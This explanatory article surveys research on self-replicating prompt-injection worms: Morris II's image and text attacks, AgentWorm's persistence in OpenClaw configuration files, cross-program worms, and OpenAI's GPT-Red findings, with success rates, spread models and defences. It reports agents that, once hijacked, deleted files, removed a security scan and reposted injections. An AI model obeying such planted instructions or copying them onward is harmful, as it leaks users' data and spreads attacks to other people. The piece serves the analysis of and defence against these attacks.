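The image attack in the first version avoids the retrieval problem because it needs no store of old emails. It targets an assistant that asks a model what to do with each new email and then acts on the answer. In the test program, the model labelled each email "reply", "forward" or "spam". The program sent emails labelled "forward" to contacts the model judged likely to be interested.

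Cohen and colleagues started with a real promotional email from the drone maker DJI. LLaVA, an openly available model that reads text and pictures, classified it as spam. After they slightly altered the attached picture, LLaVA classified the email as one to forward. Each forwarded copy reaches another assistant that may do the same. Cohen and colleagues call this spread active because the arrival of one email immediately triggers the next.

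The alteration builds on *(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), in which Eugene Bagdasaryan, Tsung-Yin Hsieh, Ben Nassi and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to hide instructions in pictures and sound. In outline, the attacker chooses the answer the model should give and calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the likelihood of that answer. The attacker then makes the changes that make it more likely, and repeats the process until the model gives it. In a preliminary test with pictures of ten kinds of worm, the method altered more than 90% of the pixels on average, but so faintly that the pictures looked much the same. It worked less often as the hidden text got longer.

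A user would see only an ordinary advertisement, which makes this attack much harder to notice than a block of instructions in a draft. But the calculation requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Cohen and colleagues reply that many models are public, that others have leaked, and that a picture made for one model might work on another, though they did not test this for the worm. The attacker must also know the exact answer that makes the program forward an email.

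The evidence for spread is thin as well. The researchers used one altered advertisement and eight emails from one author's account, each cut to 256 tokens because LLaVA could take in so little text. They did not measure how often the advertisement got forwarded, arguing that the label guarantees it. They measured whom the model chose as recipients in 80 runs, with the eight emails in different orders. The order had a large influence on where the worm would go next. The model chose the senders of the first three emails less than 34% of the time and those of the last five more than half the time.

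A second set of 80 runs tested whether the worm would keep returning to people who already had it. The researchers replaced one of the eight emails with an earlier copy of the advertisement, and LLaVA did not favour its sender. They take this as a sign that the worm would continue to reach new people, although eight emails are a very small sample.

### What the worm carries

The payload of the text attack is a list of private data from the emails in the request. In one example from the revised version, the model answers a question about a gas price, then lists an employee's personnel number and work phone number, the payroll department's general address, and the deadline for requesting paper pay stubs. Under the lenient scoring described earlier, such a reply counts as a success, even though much of the list is of little use.

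The prompt can't redirect this list to the attacker, because it affects only what the model writes, and the email program decides where the message goes. In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues therefore say the aim of leaking data is embarrassment, as when Ben's private details end up with Carla. Spam, propaganda and phishing links suit the worm better because they are useful to the attacker no matter who receives them.

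One likely exception is the first step in the first version's account of the attack, where Ben's assistant answers the attacker's own email. The request to the model already contains the prompt and other emails from Ben's store, so a model that followed the prompt would send the attacker a list straight away. The attacker could also write to Ben again later. Neither approach requires a worm, and the experiments did not measure either.

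The possible damage also depends on what the assistant can do besides writing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* states the general principle that an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its instructions. In the first version, Cohen and colleagues expected worse payloads, such as ransomware, once companies built similar models into phones, cars and operating systems. Their tests covered only leaked data and advertising.

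The revised version also measures how accurate the stolen data is. For this test, the researchers changed the prompt so that it requested only email addresses, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash expand 1,000 outgoing emails. They compared the addresses in the output with those in the input and calculated F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of listed addresses that are genuine, and recall, which the paper also calls coverage, is the share of genuine addresses that the model listed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

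F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both preprint versions appear to swap the definitions of precision and coverage, which does not affect F1. The first version's results seem to use the usual meanings, since they show perfect precision where the model made no errors and coverage below 100% where it missed some addresses.

F1 fell from 0.78 with 10 emails in the request to 0.58 with 100. The share of listed addresses that did not appear in the input rose from 26% to 37%. These figures imply that recall, the share of addresses in the input that the model listed, fell from roughly 82% to 54%. Even so, the model probably listed more addresses correctly from 100 emails than from 10.

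Many of the errors were email addresses that the model had made up from names in old threads. Some may have been correct, since companies tend to build addresses from names by a fixed pattern. The wrong ones would make the list less useful to a thief, but an invented detail about a colleague could embarrass Ben as much as a true one.

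## How realistic the threat is

Reliable copying does not by itself cause an outbreak. Each affected mailbox must, on average, affect more than one other before someone removes the worm. A product of four factors gives this average:

R = n × s × u × v

- n is the number of emails the assistant writes, each to a different person, before someone removes the worm.
- s is the share of those emails into which the model copies the prompt, which it can do only if the assistant has retrieved it.
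- u is the share of infected drafts that go out with the prompt still in them.
- v is the share of recipients whose own assistant stores the email and is vulnerable to the prompt.

If each infected mailbox infects more than one other on average (R above 1), the outbreak tends to grow with each generation. If R is below 1, it dies out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − R) mailboxes, including the first.

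In the examples below, 0.2 is roughly the success rate that Cohen and colleagues measured with 100 stored emails. The value 0.004 is the chance of picking one particular email when an assistant fetches 20 out of 5,000, assuming the model then always copies the prompt. The other numbers are invented.

| Example | n | s | u | v | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mailboxes | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 |
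| Small mailboxes, few vulnerable assistants | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Large mailboxes | 100 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

With small mailboxes, one infection leads to 3, then 9, then 27. With few vulnerable assistants, an outbreak infects two mailboxes on average, and with large mailboxes the worm rarely spreads beyond the first. Because the factors multiply, an imperfect defence can stop an outbreak. Halving both s and u in the first example cuts R from 3 to 0.75.

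A single average can hide an outbreak if some assistants are much better connected than others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups. Each well-connected agent infects 0.75 others of its own kind and 0.40 isolated agents. Each isolated agent infects 0.45 of its own kind and 0.55 well-connected ones. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they can:

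1. One well-connected agent and the chain it starts within its own group come to 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents.
2. These infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which grow to 1.6 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 2.9 through their own chains.
3. The isolated agents infect 2.9 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6 new well-connected agents.

One well-connected agent has led to 1.6 more, so the outbreak grows. A company that tested each department separately could miss this.

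### "Toy sandboxes" and single hops

Cohen and colleagues wrote the email program they attacked, so they decided how it stored, fetched and sent emails. *AgentWorm* dismisses such experiments as "toy sandboxes" that rest on strong assumptions about the application. It also says earlier self-replicating attacks were limited to a single hop and ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the poisoned text.

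The complaint about the sandbox is largely fair, though Cohen and colleagues chose one as a precaution. The complaint about single hops is wrong for the revised version of their paper, which tested the prompt over 20 simulated hops and came out more than a year before *AgentWorm*. It fits the first version better, and it partly applies even to the 20-hop test, because the researchers themselves put the poisoned email into every request. But the worm can survive when the assistant retrieves other emails, because the poisoned email stays in the store and can be retrieved later.

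*Compositional Threat Analysis* gives a more measured assessment, with three qualifications: "zero-click" has limits, there is no general channel back to the attacker, and the researchers used their own email clients and controlled data.

Commercial products have some of the weaknesses that the worm needs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract data through indirect prompt injection without any action by the user, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. In September 2026, the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, all of which Salesforce had already fixed. A poisoned sales enquiry form could take over the agents and steal customer records, according to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. These cases support the assumption that a stranger's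 text can reach an AI system and cause harm, but neither involved a prompt that copied itself.

### A worm in unmodified agent software

Researchers have since shown self-spreading prompts in software that people use. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through code repositories. *AgentWorm*, first published in March 2026 under the title ClawWorm, has the most detailed measurements. The worm targets OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal AI agent on the user's own computer. The agent can run commands, edit files and send messages. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations by April 2026.

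AgentWorm is stored in a configuration file rather than among old emails. It gets the agent to write the attack into this file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The model then treats the text as its owner's standing instructions. One part of the text carries out the payload at each restart, and another makes the agent pass the attack on when it talks to others in a shared channel.

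The researchers tried three ways of delivering the attack: a link to a web page, a malicious add-on (a "skill" in OpenClaw) and a direct message containing the attack text. They combined these with three payloads and five models and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the attack, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the attack on during an ordinary conversation.

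| | Overall success |
|---|---|
| All trials | 63% |
| Malicious skill | 82% |
| Direct message | 55% |
| Web page | 51% |
| Most vulnerable model (MiniMax-M2.5) | 84% |
| Most resistant model (Kimi-K2.5) | 40% |

Repeated attempts made the attack more likely to succeed. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after all three.

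The researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains that spread through skills averaged 4.8 hops and chains that spread through web pages averaged 4.1, because each new victim fetched the same unchanged file. Direct messages, the method closest to Morris II, averaged 3.0 because the models reworded the text as they passed it on, and an order from a coordinator could weaken into a suggestion from a colleague. Morris II avoids much of this loss by having the model copy a marked passage word for word. The two tests are hard to compare, though, because an AgentWorm victim also has to change its own configuration.

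To estimate how fast the worm would spread, the researchers assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per round of interaction. Multiplying five by the success rate gives 2.0 new infections per round for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the most vulnerable. In their simulation of 40,000 agents, at least 95% end up infected if owners clean 5% of the infected agents per round, and 37–58% if they clean half. These projections are much weaker evidence than the trials because the five contacts and the cleaning rates are assumptions, and the simulation treats all five contacts as equally vulnerable OpenClaw agents (v = 1).

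The test also left out some obstacles found in a real network. All the agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a simulated channel. The researchers acknowledge that in busy channels the attack would compete with other messages, that people might notice it, and that some owners change the default settings. They expect the attack to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop outside the laboratory.

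OpenClaw's own sandbox setting stopped the worm completely. It confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, so changes to the configuration file disappear when the session ends. Blocking shell commands stopped the payloads, but most agents still saved the attack and passed it on. Even the most specific written warnings in the configuration lowered the success rate only from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 readable public configuration files had the sandbox switched on, but many of these were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments.

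An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. The similar attack on OpenClaw succeeded in 91% of trials with the same model. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous patterns. Its scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but rewritten ones got past it.

### Spread between different programs

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) reports a worm that spreads from one agent program to another. Zha and Wang tested three open-source programs, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. The worm targets stored task lists that agents check on a schedule. When an infected agent next checks its list, it reads the attack and posts it to a shared channel, where another agent may save it to its own list.

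The worm completed three hops within each program and three across different programs, and no one had to do anything after the first message. This removes an important limitation of the Morris II tests, in which a user had to request and send drafts unless the assistant replied automatically.

The evidence is thinner than AgentWorm's. Zha and Wang report 100% success with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't give the number of trials and withhold many other measurements. Because both models followed the attack every time, the results are weak evidence about models that resist it.

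Researchers also used language models to generate attacks that keep their effect when an agent summarises or rewords them. These attacks preserved more of the instructions to persist and spread than ordinary ones did, although their exact wording still didn't survive heavy rewording. If this works as well as reported, a worm could spread without copying itself exactly, and could more easily evade a detector that looks for shared text.

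Zha and Wang propose a defence that tracks which files contain text from outside or text that a model wrote after reading it. An agent with powers such as sending messages is not allowed to load those files. If it has to read something from outside, it temporarily loses those powers. Zha and Wang prove that a worm cannot complete its cycle under these rules, provided that the software tracks every relevant read and write. They report that the defence blocked all their attacks on the one program where they tested it, without disrupting ordinary work. Email would be a harder case, because an assistant that answers strangers has to read outside text and then send a message. Under a strict reading of the rules, it could not do that without some external check.

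### OpenAI finds the same behaviour

The models in the Morris II papers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might have learned to ignore such prompts. However, OpenAI's post "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" (25 September 2026) shows that at least some of the company's 2026 models had not. OpenAI discovered this in June using GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models so that the company can fix their weaknesses before wider release (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). For this experiment, OpenAI also required the attack to make the target repeat the injection somewhere others could read it.

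- **Email:** A user asked an agent to reply to a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. Hidden instructions in the email made the agent reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, including the instructions.
- **Files:** A fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another case, a fake note about earlier work led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script.
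- **Slack:** In this workplace messaging service, a series of apparently related messages gradually drew the agent away from its task. It ended up sending messages for the attacker and reposting the injection.

According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the attacker and target were both based on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, in the email and file cases, and both were GPT-5.5 in the Slack case.

All of this happened in training and evaluation environments with simulated tools, and OpenAI observed no effect outside them. Its examples also show only one agent repeating the injection. As Cross points out, they do not show a chain of agents. They are therefore weaker evidence of spread from agent to agent than the 20-hop test of Morris II, although the models are newer and the tasks more varied.

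OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of attack is new. It may have been new to OpenAI's own red-teaming, but Cohen and colleagues had defined and measured such prompts more than two years earlier and had sent OpenAI the paper.

In response, OpenAI has made self-replication one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues during training. Future models will therefore encounter such attacks before release, and the company expects them to be more resistant as a result. That expectation is reasonable, but the training does not guarantee resistance to prompts that GPT-Red does not find. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

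Newer models are probably much harder to attack. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection, according to Cross. If the remaining 2.87% were the chance that the model copies a worm, s could be at most 0.0287. With the invented values u = 0.5 and v = 0.3 from above, an assistant that retrieved the poisoned email every time would still have to write to more than 230 people for the outbreak to grow, compared with 7 if the model always copied the prompt.

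The score could still understate the risk, because it averages many attacks, while a worm repeats one that works. If a few unusual prompts succeed almost every time, an attacker who finds one will do far better than 2.87%.

The threat also depends heavily on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a US government evaluation in which hijacked agents running DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out login details in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A worm could therefore keep spreading among people with cheaper or older assistants after the best models had become resistant.

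### Would anyone notice?

Another objection to Morris II is that the prompt is visible, so a person who approves drafts would delete it. Cohen and colleagues concede that an attentive reader would see the leaked data, but doubt that people will keep reading carefully.

The copying is much less conspicuous in OpenAI's email example. People are used to seeing an earlier message quoted below a reply, so they would hardly notice the quotation, though they might notice a sudden switch to Spanish. A detector like the Virtual Donkey, which looks for overlapping text, would probably flag the reply, but it would also flag every harmless reply in which the assistant quotes the original message.

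However, the example is limited as a worm because a reply normally goes back to the sender of the poisoned email, whose mailbox already contains the prompt. The prompt reaches someone new only if others are copied in, someone forwards the conversation, or the agent also repeats it in unrelated emails.

Human approval remains a strong defence where people use it, but agent software increasingly works without it. By default, OpenClaw carries out whatever action the model chooses, with no second check. *AgentWorm* describes an OpenClaw user who found that approving actions took 20 to 30 minutes a day and switched to an older version. Cohen and colleagues predicted this behaviour, though this is only one complaint. For an agent that posts messages on a schedule, u is close to 1 because there is no draft for anyone to read.

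### Waiting for enough assistants

In early 2024, few people had an assistant that could read their email and write replies, so even a perfect prompt would usually have reached mailboxes with no assistant to act on it. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues forecast that worms of this kind would appear in real products, perhaps within "two-three years".

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler argued in August 2026 that attackers may be waiting for this to change. He imagines them collecting email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts for months or years, then striking once most of the owners have AI that reads incoming messages. This is speculation, and attackers who wait risk developers fixing the weakness first. But he is right that the danger depends on how many people use such AI. Even 40,000 OpenClaw agents are very few compared with everyone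 who uses email. A company that gives all its staff the same assistant is a more promising target, because v could be close to 1 for internal email.

Attackers also have simpler options. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that an attack can reach many agents through a shared add-on or a mass message, without spreading between agents. This already happens with add-ons. A study it cites examined 98,380 public agent skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, but found no self-spreading outbreak. A worm's main advantage over ordinary spam is that it arrives from someone the recipient knows, which helps it get past filters and lists of approved senders.

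No public report up to early December 2026 describes a self-copying prompt spreading among real users. When OpenAI published its finding in September, it said it knew of no real incident involving one. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) describes the other kind of worm, which breaks into computers. That worm was also a research prototype.

The three-year forecast by Cohen and colleagues has come true only in part. Within about two years, researchers had made self-spreading prompts work in unmodified agent software, and Cohen and colleagues had listed their own demonstration on Gemini Workspace. Nobody has reported criminal use, but the forecast period does not end until March 2027.
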